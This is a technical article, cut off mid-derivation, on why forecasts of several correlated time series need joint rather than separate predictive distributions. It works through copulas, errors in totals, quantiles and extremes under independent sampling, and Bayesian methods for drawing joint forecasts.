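# Joint and separate posterior predictive forecasts for several correlated time series

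## Separate and joint forecasts of several series

A probabilistic forecast assigns probabilities to the possible future values of a quantity, whereas a point forecast gives a single value. Forecasters often predict several related quantities at once, such as electricity demand in neighbouring regions or sales of one product in many shops. They can make a separate distribution for each quantity or one joint distribution over all of them. Separate forecasts are easier to make and plot, and they are enough to answer a question about one region at one hour.

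A planner at an electricity company that serves two regions from the same power stations might have a good forecast of each region's demand at six tomorrow evening, but need a forecast of the total. The expected total is the sum of the two expected demands, however the regions are related. But the planner also has to decide how much reserve capacity to keep running, which depends on the chance of a very high total. That chance is larger if high demand tends to occur in both regions on the same evening than if it occurs at different times, and the separate regional forecasts contain no information about which is the case.

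### The basic terms

A *predictive distribution* assigns a probability to every range of values of a future quantity. Its 0.9 *quantile* is the value that the outcome has a 90% chance of not exceeding. A *forecast interval* runs from one quantile to another, so the range between the 0.1 and 0.9 quantiles is an 80% interval. *Coverage* is the share of outcomes that land inside such intervals over a long run of forecasts. If the planner's 80% intervals contain the outcome on only 60 evenings in 100, they are most likely too narrow.

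A *marginal forecast* is the predictive distribution of one series at one future date. A *joint predictive distribution* covers all the future values together, including how they vary with each other. It is easiest to picture as a long list of simulated futures, called *joint draws*, each with a value for every series.

*Covariance* measures whether two quantities tend to be high together. Write μ₁ and μ₂ for the expected demand in the two regions. The covariance is the average, over all possible futures, of the product of the two deviations:

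Cov(y₁, y₂) = E[(y₁ − μ₁)(y₂ − μ₂)]

The covariance is positive if the regions tend to overshoot their expected values together, and negative if one tends to overshoot when the other falls short. Dividing it by the two standard deviations gives the *correlation*, which always lies between −1 and 1. The planner needs the *forecast covariance*, the covariance under the predictive distribution, which can differ considerably from the covariance in the historical record. Demand in two regions may rise and fall together every year because of winter heating, but if both forecasts already allow for the season, only deviations from those forecasts contribute to the forecast covariance.

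### The posterior predictive distribution

In Bayesian statistics the standard predictive distribution is the *posterior predictive distribution*, the distribution of future data given past data:

p(y|D) = ∫ p(y|θ) p(θ|D) dθ

Here D is the past data, y is the future value, and θ stands for the model's unknown parameters, such as the growth rate of demand. p(y|θ) is the forecast the model would give if the forecaster knew θ exactly. The posterior distribution, p(θ|D), describes how plausible each value of θ is given the data. The integral averages the forecasts over the posterior. A forecaster who instead uses a single best estimate of θ ignores the uncertainty about θ and usually gets a forecast distribution that is too narrow.

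So far y has been one number, but nothing in the formula requires that. In Stan's *Posterior Predictive Sampling*, a chapter from the documentation of a widely used program for Bayesian models, every variable in the formula may stand for several quantities at once. Let y be the vector (y₁, y₂) of demand in both regions, and the same integral gives the joint predictive distribution. The marginal forecast for region 1 then follows by integrating region 2 out:

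p(y₁|D) = ∫ p(y₁, y₂|D) dy₂

This adds up the probabilities of all joint outcomes in which region 1 has the value y₁, whatever happens in region 2. With a list of joint draws, we can do this by simply keeping the column for region 1 and ignoring the other.

The joint integral can produce correlation even where the model has none for fixed θ. The forecast covariance splits into two parts:

Cov(y₁, y₂|D) = E[Cov(y₁, y₂|θ) | D] + Cov(E[y₁|θ], E[y₂|θ] | D)

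The expected value of Cov(y₁, y₂|θ) is the covariance that would remain if the forecaster knew the parameters, for example because one cold front reaches both regions. The covariance of the two conditional means arises only because the parameters are unknown. Suppose demand in each region is 100 plus an unknown growth term common to both, plus local noise that is independent between regions. If the growth term and the noise each have a standard deviation of 5, each region's forecast has variance 25 + 25 = 50. The covariance between the forecasts is 25, all from the shared growth term, so their correlation is 0.5.

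*From Predictions to Decisions* (Wen, Osband and colleagues, 2021) gives a starker version with a coin. One forecaster is sure that the coin has a 2/3 chance of landing heads on every toss. Another thinks there is a 2/3 chance that it always lands heads and a 1/3 chance that it always lands tails. Both give a 1/3 chance of tails on any single toss, but the probability of ten tails in a row is 1 in 59,049 for the first forecaster and 1 in 3 for the second.

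### Marginal forecasts do not determine the joint distribution

A smaller example proves the general result. Suppose each of the planner's two regions contains one large factory, which tomorrow evening will draw either 0 or 100 megawatts with equal probability. Both marginal forecasts give exactly these probabilities, but the distribution of the total also depends on how the two factories' draws are related.

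| Relation between the factories | Chance of total 0 | Chance of total 100 | Chance of total 200 | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 0 |
| Moving together | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Moving oppositely | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 |

The factories' electricity demand might rise and fall together because they supply the same customer, or move in opposite directions because their owner runs one production line at a time and switches it between sites. The expected total is 100 megawatts in every row, but the chance that the planner has to supply 200 megawatts ranges from zero to one half.

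Other joint distributions are also possible. Let q be the chance that both factories run. Since each runs with chance 1/2, the chance that only the factory in region 1 runs is 1/2 − q, and likewise for region 2. That leaves a chance of q that neither runs. Any q between 0 and 1/2 gives a valid joint distribution with the same marginals, and the covariance is 10,000q − 2,500. The marginal forecasts therefore leave one number, q, undetermined, and the distribution of the total depends on it.

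*Foundation Model Forecasts* (Perez-Diaz, Loach and colleagues, 2025) proves in general form that the same holds for continuous quantities. The proof compares two extreme ways of joining the same marginals. In the *comonotone* one, the series are perfectly dependent and reach their high quantiles together. In the opposite one, each is high exactly when the other is low. The probability that both regions come in above their medians is 1/2 under the comonotone forecast, zero under the opposite one, and 1/4 under independence. With more than two series, one can couple two of them in these different ways and leave the rest independent, so the marginals still do not determine the joint forecast.

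Planners usually judge a forecast by comparing it with outcomes region by region. *Forecast Collapse in Time-Series Foundation Models* (2026) proves that an error measure computed this way, one series at a time, cannot detect the dependence across series. Re-matching the forecasts and outcomes of different series, while keeping each series' own forecast–outcome relation intact, can change the correlation across series but leaves the measured error the same. A planner can therefore have an excellent forecasting record in every region and still have a badly wrong forecast of the total.

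Separate forecasts can also lead to a worse choice, even when each marginal probability is correct. Wen and colleagues describe a recommender that must offer two films out of four to a user of unknown type, with the aim that the user likes at least one. Film 1 appeals almost certainly to one type of user and hardly at all to the other, and film 2 does the reverse, so each has a 50% chance of success. Films 3 and 4 appeal moderately to both types, and each has a 62% chance. Ranking the films by these separate probabilities selects films 3 and 4, but the chance that the user likes neither is more than 10%. Films 1 and 2 together succeed almost every time, because each appeals to the type of user that the other doesn't.

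### Sklar's theorem and copulas

Since the marginals leave the dependence open, it would be convenient to treat dependence as a separate object. Sklar's theorem, which the mathematician Abe Sklar published in 1959, makes this possible. Let F₁(y₁) be the probability that series 1 comes in at or below y₁, and define F₂, F₃ and so on in the same way. By the theorem, any joint distribution F of K series has the form

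F(y₁, …, y_K) = C(F₁(y₁), …, F_K(y_K))

The function C is a *copula*, the part of a joint distribution that describes dependence, separated from the marginals. Formally, it is a joint distribution of K numbers, each uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. By the same theorem, any copula combined with any set of marginals gives a valid joint distribution.

In the factory example, each factory has a 1/2 chance of drawing 0 megawatts or less, so the chance that both are idle is C(1/2, 1/2). This is 1/4 if the factories are independent, where C(u, v) = uv; 1/2 if they move together, where C(u, v) = min(u, v); and 0 if they move oppositely, where C(u, v) = max(u + v − 1, 0). These are the table's entries for a total of 0.

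We can simulate two factories by drawing a level uniformly between 0 and 1 for each and running the factory if its level is above 1/2. Each factory then runs half the time, however the levels are related. Using the same level for both makes the factories move together, using u for one and 1 − u for the other makes them move oppositely, and drawing the levels independently makes the factories independent. The copula specifies how the levels are drawn jointly, and each factory's marginal forecast converts its level into megawatts.

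(With continuous marginals there is exactly one copula for each joint distribution. The factories have only two possible values each, so many copulas agree on C(1/2, 1/2) and lead to the same joint forecast. This makes no difference to the planner.)

The theorem does not provide the right copula, which has to come from past data, a model of how the series arise, or judgement. If we draw each region separately from its own marginal forecast and add up the results, we assume that the regions are independent, with C(u, v) = uv. This *independent sampling* "imposes one particular coupling" (Choi, Jang and colleagues, 2026, *Interweaving Marginals into Multivariate Sample Paths*). That coupling is probably a poor one for regions under the same weather, and how much error it causes depends on the statistic that the planner wants.

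### One series at several dates

The integral, the proof and Sklar's theorem above also apply when y₁ and y₂ are January and February of the same series instead of different regions. *When Quantiles Do Not Suffice, Use Sample Paths Instead*, a post on the forecasting blog Minimize Regret, describes a manager who has quantiles for a business division's costs in each month and asks for a 50% interval for the whole year. Adding up the twelve 25% quantiles does not, in general, give the 25% quantile of the annual total. The post instead simulates whole years, sums each simulated year and takes quantiles of the sums, which gives an interval from 1,760 to 2,145.

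On a chart, a shaded band around a line usually shows a separate marginal forecast for each date, although it looks like a forecast of a path. Perez-Diaz and colleagues point out that the line in the middle joins the averages or medians for each date, so it is smoother than any path the series is likely to follow.

In practice the two kinds of dependence occur together. A forecast for ten regions over twelve months covers 120 future values, each with its own marginal forecast. There are 7,140 pairs of these values that may covary.

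### Using other series as inputs is not joint forecasting

A model can use the history of every region and still give no joint distribution of their future values. The forecast p(y₁ | history of all regions) uses the other regions' histories as evidence about y₁, the future value for region 1. Describing how y₁ and y₂ vary together requires the joint forecast p(y₁, y₂ | history of all regions).

Recent time series foundation models are trained in advance on very many series, so that users can apply them to new data without refitting. One of them, Amazon's Chronos-2 (Ansari, Shchur and colleagues, 2026), has one set of layers that combines information over time within a series and another that combines information across related series. On a benchmark of 100 forecasting tasks, switching on the layers that work across series raised the model's skill score, its average percentage improvement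 over a simple seasonal baseline, by 4.1 points. But the model outputs 21 quantiles for each series at each future step, and its training objective averages a separate error for every quantile, series and step. The objective therefore does not measure how well the model captures dependence between series.

Google's TimesFM-3 has a similar design, and Jain and Sen (2026) report in *TimesFM-3* that it too forecasts better with the other series than without them. It gives nine quantiles per series per step. Both teams describe their model as forecasting several series "jointly". The models do take in and process the series together, but they do not give the user a joint predictive distribution. Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PathFM*, classify both models and Toto-2.0 as producing only marginal quantiles. Their own model, PathFM, generates complete joint draws.

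Evidence suggests that modelling dependence still helps after each marginal forecast has taken account of all the series. Choi and colleagues took the marginal forecasts of Chronos-2, TimesFM-3 and TiRex-2 and added dependence estimated from past data. Scores for the joint forecast improved on average for all three models, compared with independent sampling, even when the models had already used the history of every series. Such models also do not always use that history well. In *When Time Series Foundation Models Fail Under Cross-Channel Dependence*, Choi, Jang and colleagues (2026) report controlled tests in which forecasts did not consistently reflect useful relationships between series, although simple statistical models fitted to the same data recovered them.

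## Which summary statistics need the joint distribution

Independent sampling gives exactly the right answer for some statistics and badly wrong answers for others, which can be too high or too low. To make the errors easy to compute, suppose the planner's company serves ten regions. Each region's forecast for tomorrow evening is a normal distribution with mean 100 megawatts and standard deviation 10, the ten are jointly normal, and every pair of regions has a correlation of 0.5. All ten marginal forecasts are correct, so any error comes from treating the regions as independent.

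### Expected values

As with two regions, the expected total is the sum of the expected demands, here 1,000 megawatts, whatever the correlation. In a table of joint draws, with a row for each draw and a column for each region, the average of the row totals equals the sum of the ten column averages. Sampling the regions independently amounts to shuffling each column separately, which does not change its average.

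The same argument works for the expected value of any sum whose terms each depend on only one future value. For example, each of the ten regions has a 5% chance of exceeding its own 95th percentile, so the expected number of regions exceeding theirs is 0.5, with or without correlation. If each region has its own cost function, the expected total cost can also be computed from the marginal forecasts alone.

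Expected values of products are different. Hu and Kang (2026), in *Coherence is not enough*, use the number of unemployed people, which is the unemployment rate r times the size of the labour force N:

E(rN) = E(r)E(N) + Cov(r, N)

In one example, two scenarios are equally likely: a labour force of 100 with 10% unemployed, and a labour force of 200 with 20% unemployed. The number of unemployed is then 10 or 40, with an average of 25. A forecaster who draws the rate and the labour force independently gets an average of 0.15 × 150 = 22.5, which is too low by 2.5, the covariance between the rate and the labour force.

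### The spread of a total

Write dᵢ = Yᵢ − μᵢ for the amount by which series i deviates from its expected value. The total deviates by d₁ + … + dₙ, and the square of that sum contains every dᵢ² once and every product dᵢdⱼ twice. Taking expected values gives

Var(ΣYᵢ) = Σσᵢ² + 2Σσᵢⱼ

where σᵢ² is the variance of series i, σᵢⱼ is the forecast covariance of series i and j, and the second sum runs over all pairs with i < j. Independent sampling sets the second sum to zero. If all n series have the same variance σ² and every pair has correlation ρ, there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, each with covariance ρσ², so

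Var(ΣYᵢ) = nσ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The derivation does not assume normal distributions. If the correlations differ between pairs but the variances are equal, the formula still holds with ρ as the average correlation.

For the ten regions the variance is 10 × 100 × 5.5 = 5,500, so the total has a standard deviation of 74.2 megawatts. The standard deviation would be 31.6 if the regions were independent and 100 if they were comonotone. A planner who assumes independence gets a 90% interval from 948 to 1,052 megawatts, but the total falls inside it only about 52% of the time. The correct interval runs from 878 to 1,122. If the planner keeps 1,052 megawatts available, expecting a shortage on 5% of evenings, there will be a shortage on 24% of them.

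Small correlations matter when there are many series, because the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of series. With 50 series and an average correlation of only 0.05, the standard deviation of the total is √3.45 = 1.86 times what it would be under independence, and a nominal 90% interval that assumes independence covers the total only about 62% of the time.

*Hierarchies Everywhere* (Hollyman, Petropoulos and Tipping, 2022) repeats a more extreme example from a textbook by West and Harrison. Demand for each of 1,000 products has a variance of 100, of which 1 comes from a factor shared by all the products and 99 from noise specific to the product. Someone forecasting a single product could ignore the shared factor, since knowing it exactly would reduce the variance by only 1%. But in total demand, the shared factor contributes a variance of 1,000,000 and the product-specific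 noise contributes 99,000. Assuming the products are independent would give a variance of 100,000, and a standard deviation less than a third of the correct one.

The error has the opposite sign if the correlations are negative, as they might be when a company moves production between regions. At a correlation of −0.1 between every pair of the ten regions, the standard deviation of the total is 10 and independent sampling still gives 31.6. (The common correlation cannot go below −1/(n − 1), here −0.11, because the variance of the total would then be negative.)

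### Differences and rankings

For a difference, the covariance enters with a minus sign:

Var(Y₁ − Y₂) = σ₁² + σ₂² − 2σ₁₂

For two of the ten regions, the variance of the difference is 100 + 100 − 100 = 100, so the standard deviation is 10. Independent sampling gives 14.1. When regions are positively correlated, independent forecasts are too narrow for totals and too wide for differences, so multiplying every interval by the same safety factor cannot correct both.

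*Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (2025) evaluates a joint forecast partly on a difference of this kind, the difference in geopotential (a measure of height) between two pressure levels in the atmosphere, which matters for predicting tropical cyclones. It also evaluates forecasts of wind speed, which combines an east–west and a north–south component. The marginal forecasts of the two components determine the expected square of the wind speed, which is the sum of the components' expected squares, but not the chance of a gale, which also depends on how often both components are large together.

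A ranking of two series depends on the sign of their difference. Suppose two series have means 105 and 100, and both have standard deviation 10. The first is higher with probability Φ(5/s), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function and s is the standard deviation of the difference. If the series are independent, s is 14.1 and the probability is 64%. At a correlation of 0.8, s is 6.3 and the probability is 79%. Positive correlation makes the series with the higher mean more likely to rank first, because errors common to both series cancel in the difference. Win probabilities in an election forecast depend on correlation in a similar way.

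With two normal series, the one with the higher mean is more likely to have the higher value, whatever their correlation. The marginal forecasts are therefore enough to identify the favourite, but with three or more series they may not be. For example, if three series have identical marginal forecasts, the first two could be almost perfectly correlated and the third independent of both. Sampling the series independently would give each a 1/3 chance of having the highest value. Under the joint forecast, the third has a chance of about 1/2, because the first two are nearly always equal, and the first two have about 1/4 each.

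*Forecast Collapse in Time-Series Foundation Models* considers rankings of many series at one date. A model whose training scored each series separately can still rank them well if it predicts every expected value well. But measuring errors one series at a time does not guarantee a good ranking, so the paper recommends adding a term to the training objective that rewards correlation between predicted and actual values across series at each date. It says this is still not enough for users who need realistic scenarios, for whom the objective has to score the joint distribution more fully.

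### Maxima and simultaneous extremes

The planner may care about the worst region instead of the total, for example if each region has its own transformer that can overload. If the regions were independent, the chance that at least one of the ten exceeded its own 95th percentile would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. With a correlation of 0.5 between regions, it would be about 25%.

The expected number of exceedances is 0.5 either way, so correlation only changes how they cluster. On evenings with at least one exceedance, the average number is about 2.0 with the correlation and 1.2 without it. The planner who samples independently therefore overestimates how often at least one region overloads and underestimates how many overload at once.

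Correlation also lowers the expected maximum. At a correlation of 0.5, each region's deviation can be written as the sum of a shared part and a separate part, each with a standard deviation of 7.1. The shared part moves all ten regions equally, so only the highest of the ten separate parts affects the expected maximum, which is 110.9 megawatts, compared with 115.4 under independence. But the shared part makes the maximum less predictable, with a standard deviation of 8.2 instead of 5.9.

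For jointly normal series, raising any of the correlations without changing the marginals cannot raise the chance that at least one series exceeds its threshold. This rule can fail for other distributions. Statisticians have studied this probability closely because, when they test many hypotheses at once, it is the chance of at least one false positive. Dey (2021), in *Behaviour of FWER in Normal Distributions*, simulated 100 equally correlated normal variables, each with a 0.05% chance of exceeding its threshold. The chance of at least one exceedance fell from 4.6% at a correlation of 0.1 to 2.65% at 0.5. Das and Bhandari (2019), in *Bound on FWER for correlated normal distribution*, prove that for a very large number of variables this chance is at most α(1 − ρ), where α is the expected number of exceedances and ρ is the correlation. With α = 0.05 and ρ = 0.5, this limiting bound is 2.5%,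 slightly below Dey's figure for 100 variables.

Independent sampling makes the opposite error for simultaneous extremes. At a correlation of 0.5, the chance that two given regions both exceed their 95th percentiles is about 1.2%, but independent sampling gives 0.25%. If each region relies on the other for emergency power, the independent forecast understates the chance that neither can help by a factor of about five. The marginals and the correlation do not fully determine this probability, because a copula with stronger tail dependence can have the same correlation and a higher chance of a joint extreme.

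These effects also occur across the dates of a single series. Perez-Diaz and colleagues consider an engineer who wants to know when a machine's vibration will first exceed a safety limit. If the forecast probability of exceeding the limit at step j is pⱼ and the steps are treated as independent, the probability of staying within the limit for the first k steps is (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₖ). Vibration usually stays high or low for a while, so exceedances come in runs, and assuming independence underestimates how long a run lasts.

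An interval for each date is different from a band that should contain the whole path, and the same distinction applies to the ten regions. Each region has a 90% chance of landing inside its own 90% interval, but the chance that all ten do is only 35% under independence and 51% at a correlation of 0.5. A planner who wants a 90% chance of covering all ten regions needs wider intervals in both cases, but assuming independence when the regions are correlated makes them wider than necessary.

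### Quantiles of a total

The mean of the total is the sum of the regional means, but its quantiles depend on the joint distribution. Each of the ten regions has a 95th percentile of 116.4 megawatts, and these add up to 1,164. The 95th percentile of the total is 1,122 megawatts, and the total has only a 1.3% chance of exceeding 1,164. For the total to reach 1,164, the regions must average 116.4 megawatts on the same evening, which happens less often than any one region reaches that level.

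For normal forecasts, Hu and Kang give the size of the gap. The sum of the quantiles at level α exceeds the quantile of the total by

z_α × (Σσᵢ − σ_total)

where z_α is the standard normal quantile, 1.645 at the 95% level. Here that is 1.645 × (100 − 74.2), or about 42 megawatts. Below the median z_α is negative, so the summed quantiles are too low there. An interval from the summed 5% quantiles to the summed 95% quantiles is therefore too wide at both ends, and for the ten regions it covers 97% instead of 90%. In Hu and Kang's forecasts of Australian tourism, the typical error at the national level was larger than the whole width of the correct 90% interval.

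Quantiles do add when the series are comonotone, meaning that they all rise with a single random level U. As *Value-at-Risk, Tail Value-at-Risk and upper tail transform* (2025) explains, the total then rises with U too, so it reaches its 95th percentile at U = 0.95, where every series reaches its own. Adding quantiles therefore amounts to assuming perfect dependence. The ten regions, like most real groups of series, are between perfect dependence and independence.

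For normal forecasts, summed quantiles above the median give a cautious upper limit for the same quantile of the total, but this does not hold in general. Hu and Kang give a small counterexample in which two independent events each have a 4% chance of happening. The 95% quantile of each is 0, so the quantiles sum to 0. The chance that neither happens is 0.96² = 92.2%, which is below 95%, so the 95% quantile of the number of events is 1.

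Imamura and Kato (2025), in *A Note on Subadditivity of Value at Risks (VaRs)*, prove that summed quantiles are an upper limit on the total's quantiles at every level only if the series are comonotone. Most of the argument follows from the fact that the average of a distribution's quantiles over all levels is its mean. Because means add, the summed quantiles and the total's quantiles have the same average. If the summed quantiles were never too low, they would therefore have to be exactly right at every level, which for series with finite means happens only under comonotonicity. The proof requires finite means, and Imamura and Kato give a counterexample whose tails are too heavy to meet that condition.

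A planner who wants a safe limit on the total without knowing how the series depend on each other can use the average of the worst 5% of outcomes instead of the 95% quantile. The total's average over its worst 5% is never more than the sum of each series' average over its own worst 5%, whatever the dependence.

Another option is to compute the full range of values that the marginals allow. Hu and Kang do this for two stores whose demands follow right-skewed gamma distributions with means of 40 and 60 and standard deviations of 20 and 10. The 95% quantile of total demand is 140.7 if the two demands are independent and 154.9 if they are comonotone (perfectly positively dependent). Over all possible kinds of dependence it ranges from 114.0 to 166.4, so comonotone demands do not give the highest quantile.

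Such a range is wide, but it can be enough to support a conclusion. *Predictive Uncertainty with Revised Economic Data* (2026) uses bounds of this kind to determine which conclusions about an economic series, such as that it is decelerating, hold under every kind of dependence and which need a particular assumption. In one case the bounds supported a probability of 77% but not the 95% calculated by assuming independence.

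 Strictly, the 95% claim rests on whichever reference assumption the forecaster makes about dependence, while the 77% claim needs none.

### Updating one series after observing another

Forecasts often arrive before some of the outcomes do. Suppose the meters in region 2 report early. For two jointly normal series, observing y₂ = a changes the forecast of y₁ to a normal distribution with

E[y₁ | y₂ = a] = μ₁ + ρ(σ₁/σ₂)(a − μ₂)

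Var(y₁ | y₂ = a) = σ₁²(1 − ρ²)

If ρ = 0, both lines return the original forecast, so a planner who assumes independence learns nothing about one region from an observation in another, however surprising it is.

Suppose demand in region 2 turns out to be 120 megawatts, 20 above its expected value. At a correlation of 0.5, the expected demand in each of the other nine regions rises from 100 to 110, and its standard deviation falls from 10 to 8.7. Their combined expected demand rises from 900 to 990, and its standard deviation falls from 67 to 50. Under independence, the forecast for the nine stays at 900 with a standard deviation of 30. The top of its 90% interval is 949, well below 990.

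With several observed series, the covariances take the form of matrices. Let A be the series still to come and B the observed ones:

E[y_A | y_B = b] = μ_A + Σ_AB Σ_BB⁻¹ (b − μ_B)

Var(y_A | y_B = b) = Σ_AA − Σ_AB Σ_BB⁻¹ Σ_BA

Σ_AB holds the covariances between the two groups, and Σ_AA and Σ_BB hold those within each group. Hollyman and colleagues use this kind of update as an approximation when they know the means and covariances but not the full distribution.

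The observed quantity can also be the total. *Perspectives on Constrained Forecasting* (West, 2020) gives the formula for normal distributions, which divides the forecast error in the total among the series in proportion to each one's covariance with the total. Assuming independence still allows an update in this case, but the error is then divided in proportion to the variances alone, so a series that moves closely with the others gets too small a share.

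For distributions without such a formula, one can keep only the joint draws that roughly match the observation, but this quickly becomes inefficient. West's example used two series and a tolerance of half a percent around the observed total, and kept only about 0.5% to 1.5% of the draws.

### Expected loss and the distribution of loss

West warns against using these formulas when nobody has observed the total. For example, a manager's sales target is not data, because setting it provides no information about what customers will buy. West instead looks for the individual forecasts with the lowest expected loss among those that add up to the target.

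His main example is a forecast of next month's revenue at each of 100 stores. The median forecast of total revenue is 4,775 in scaled units, and the store forecasts have to add up to 4,281. The loss is the absolute error summed over stores. Each term involves only one store, so the expected loss and the best store forecasts depend only on the marginal forecasts.

West then replaced the full covariance matrix with its diagonal, which keeps each store's variance but sets all correlations to zero. The best forecasts did not change, and the expected loss stayed at a little over 5 per store. But the loss ranged from about 2 to 12 per store under the full matrix and was far more concentrated under the diagonal one. Some correlations between stores were negative but most were positive, so in some months most stores would exceed their low forecasts and the errors would add up. West concludes that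 the independence model "massively understates" the uncertainty in both the total and the loss. Both distributions come from models, so the comparison shows the effect of assuming independence but does not test either model against actual revenue.

In a smaller example with two series, the 95% quantile of the loss rose from 6.86 to 7.45 to 7.90 as the dependence parameter went from −0.7 to 0 to 0.7. The simulated average losses also differed a little, from 3.38 down to 3.10, but dependence cannot be the reason, since the marginals and the chosen forecasts are the same in all three cases. So a manager who only wants the lowest expected loss can ignore the correlations here, but one who has to set money aside for a bad month needs to account for them.

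### Which statistics need a joint forecast

The table lists the error from independent sampling when correlations are positive. Negative correlations reverse the direction of most of these errors. The figures are for the ten regions with a correlation of 0.5, except for the ranking, which uses means of 105 and 100 and a correlation of 0.8.

| Summary statistic | Needs the joint forecast? | Error from independent sampling | Correct value | Value under independence |
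|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected total | No | None | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Expected number of series above a threshold | No | None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Expected loss, summed over series | No | None | – | – |
| Distribution of that loss | Yes | Usually too narrow | – | – |
| Expected product of two series | Yes | Too low | 10,050 | 10,000 |
| Forecast covariance of two series | Yes | Always zero | 50 | 0 |
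| Standard deviation of the total | Yes | Too low | 74.2 | 31.6 |
| 95% quantile of the total | Yes | Too low | 1,122 | 1,052 |
| Standard deviation of a difference | Yes | Too high | 10 | 14.1 |
| Chance that the favourite of two ranks first | Yes | Too low | 79% | 64% |
| Expected maximum | Yes | Too high | 110.9 | 115.4 |
| Chance that at least one series exceeds its 95th percentile | Yes | Too high | 25% | 40% |
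| Chance that two given series both do | Yes | Too low | 1.2% | 0.25% |
| Expected value of one series after another comes in 20 too high | Yes | No update | 110 | 100 |

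## Drawing joint forecasts from a Bayesian model

A Bayesian model can supply all of these statistics from one set of joint draws, so each total, maximum or ranking does not need its own formula. The accuracy of the answers depends on how well the draws capture the dependence between the series, which the model may omit or the code may fail to preserve.

### The sampling algorithm

Software for Bayesian models usually returns a few thousand posterior draws, each a complete parameter vector sampled from p(θ|D). The forecaster then proceeds as follows:

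1. Take one parameter vector θ.
2. Simulate every series one step ahead under that θ. Draw the random shocks (the unpredictable parts of the step) for all series together, from their joint distribution.
3. Treat the simulated values as if they had been observed, simulate the next step from them, and continue to the last date.
4. Store the result as one row, with a column for every series and date.
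5. Compute the summary statistic, such as the total or the maximum, within that row.
6. Repeat with the next parameter vector.
7. Only now take means, quantiles or probabilities, across the summaries of all the rows.

Each row is generated by drawing θ from p(θ|D) and then drawing y from p(y|θ) with that θ. These two distributions are the factors in the integral that defines the posterior predictive distribution, so each row is a draw from the joint forecast.

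*Forecasting with Bayesian Panel Vector Autoregressions Using the R Package bpvars* (2026) gives steps 1 to 4 for forecasting a country's labour market, with GDP as one of the simulated variables. Its algorithm takes the future values of outside inputs as given, which can remove dependence between the forecasts without anyone noticing. Suppose demand in both of the planner's regions depends on temperature, and the planner uses the same temperature forecast in every row. The draws then omit the error in the temperature forecast, which would move demand in both regions in the same direction. Drawing a new temperature path for each row restores this shared error.

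The summary in step 5 can be as complicated as the forecaster likes. *Bayesian precision factor models for high-dimensional macroeconomic time series* (2026) simulated 400 panels of 29 series and computed nine statistics within each panel, including the average size of the correlations between series. Among these, kurtosis, which measures how heavy the tails are, mostly lay between 9.3 and 12.6 in the simulated panels but was 17.6 in the real data, because the model's normal shocks produce too few extreme values. Computing a statistic within each draw gives its distribution under the model, but the model may be wrong.

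### How correlation enters the draws

**Correlated shocks.** A *vector autoregression* predicts each series from the recent values of all of them. For the planner's two regions, let y₁ and y₂ be the evening demand on day t, measured as a deviation from the seasonal norm:

y₁,ₜ₊₁ = a₁₁y₁,ₜ + a₁₂y₂,ₜ + e₁,ₜ₊₁

y₂,ₜ₊₁ = a₂₁y₁,ₜ + a₂₂y₂,ₜ + e₂,ₜ₊₁

The shocks e₁ and e₂ have standard deviations s₁ and s₂ and correlation r. To simulate them, draw two independent standard normal numbers u₁ and u₂ and set

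e₁ = s₁u₁

e₂ = s₂(ru₁ + √(1 − r²)u₂)

Both shocks contain u₁, which gives them the covariance rs₁s₂. Here θ consists of the four coefficients, the two standard deviations and the correlation r, so each row also uses its own posterior draw of r.

As an example, let a₁₁ = a₂₂ = 0.6, a₁₂ = 0.3 and a₂₁ = 0, with both standard deviations at 10 megawatts and r = 0.5. The forecasts have a covariance of 50 and a correlation of 0.5 one day ahead. Two days ahead, the covariance rises to 86 and the correlation to 0.58, because the first day's shock in region 2 carries over into both regions. Even if the shocks are independent (r = 0), this carry-over raises the correlation from zero one day ahead to 0.13 two days ahead.

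Several series may respond to a shared hidden state, such as the condition of the credit market. Mori and Hisakado (2026), in *Temporal Coarse-Graining of Multi-Sector Default Count Data Generates Posterior-Implied Copulas*, model monthly corporate defaults in 13 sectors from 1981 to 2021. Each sector's default probability depends on its own baseline, its own noise and up to two hidden factors. One factor raises defaults in most sectors together, and the other shifts them between sectors. Each month, a factor keeps a fixed fraction of its previous value and receives a new shock. If the factors' paths were known, defaults in different sectors would be independent. The forecasts are correlated because each draw uses the same simulated factor paths for all 13 sectors.

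Because the factors are persistent, dependence is stronger over a year than over a month. A bad credit market lasts, while the sectors' own noise largely averages out. The largest eigenvalue of the 13 sectors' correlation matrix would be 1 if they were uncorrelated and 13 if they were perfectly correlated. Mori and Hisakado found that it rose from 2.5 in monthly data to 5.2 in annual data. Part of that rise is noise, since with only 40 years of annual data, chance alone would give a little over 2 even if the sectors were uncorrelated. A correlation matrix estimated from monthly data would therefore understate a portfolio's risk over a year. In forecasts of annual defaults, the factor models had better interval coverage for the portfolio total than models without dynamics, whose intervals were too narrow.

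Hidden factors also make it possible to compute each series separately. *Bayesian forecasting of multivariate time series* (2019) describes an approach in which one model simulates the common factors and a separate model for each series takes the simulated factors as inputs. The series models can run in parallel. This preserves the dependence between series as long as each numbered draw uses the same factor path in every series.

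Each series can also have its own hidden states, with shocks that are correlated across series. Clark, in *Forecasting and forecast evaluation in mvgam*, fits a model of this kind to three simulated series of counts, and it forecasts better than a model with a smooth curve for each series. The comparison does not show how much the correlation helps, because the smooth curves continue in a straight line beyond the data, which forecasts poorly regardless of any correlation.

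Series can share uncertain parameters, such as the unknown growth term common to the planner's two regions. The law of total covariance quantifies the effect of these parameters.

### The law of total covariance

The law is the formula that split the planner's forecast covariance into two parts. To derive it, write mᵢ(θ) = E[Yᵢ|θ] for the expected value of series i when θ is known. A covariance is the expected product minus the product of the expected values:

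Cov(Yᵢ, Yⱼ|D) = E[YᵢYⱼ|D] − E[Yᵢ|D]E[Yⱼ|D]

For known θ, the same rule gives an expected product of Cov(Yᵢ, Yⱼ|θ) + mᵢ(θ)mⱼ(θ). Averaging this over the posterior gives E[YᵢYⱼ|D]. Likewise, E[Yᵢ|D] is the posterior average of mᵢ(θ). Substituting both,

Cov(Yᵢ, Yⱼ|D) = E[Cov(Yᵢ, Yⱼ|θ)|D] + E[mᵢmⱼ|D] − E[mᵢ|D]E[mⱼ|D]

The last two terms are the covariance of mᵢ and mⱼ over the posterior, so

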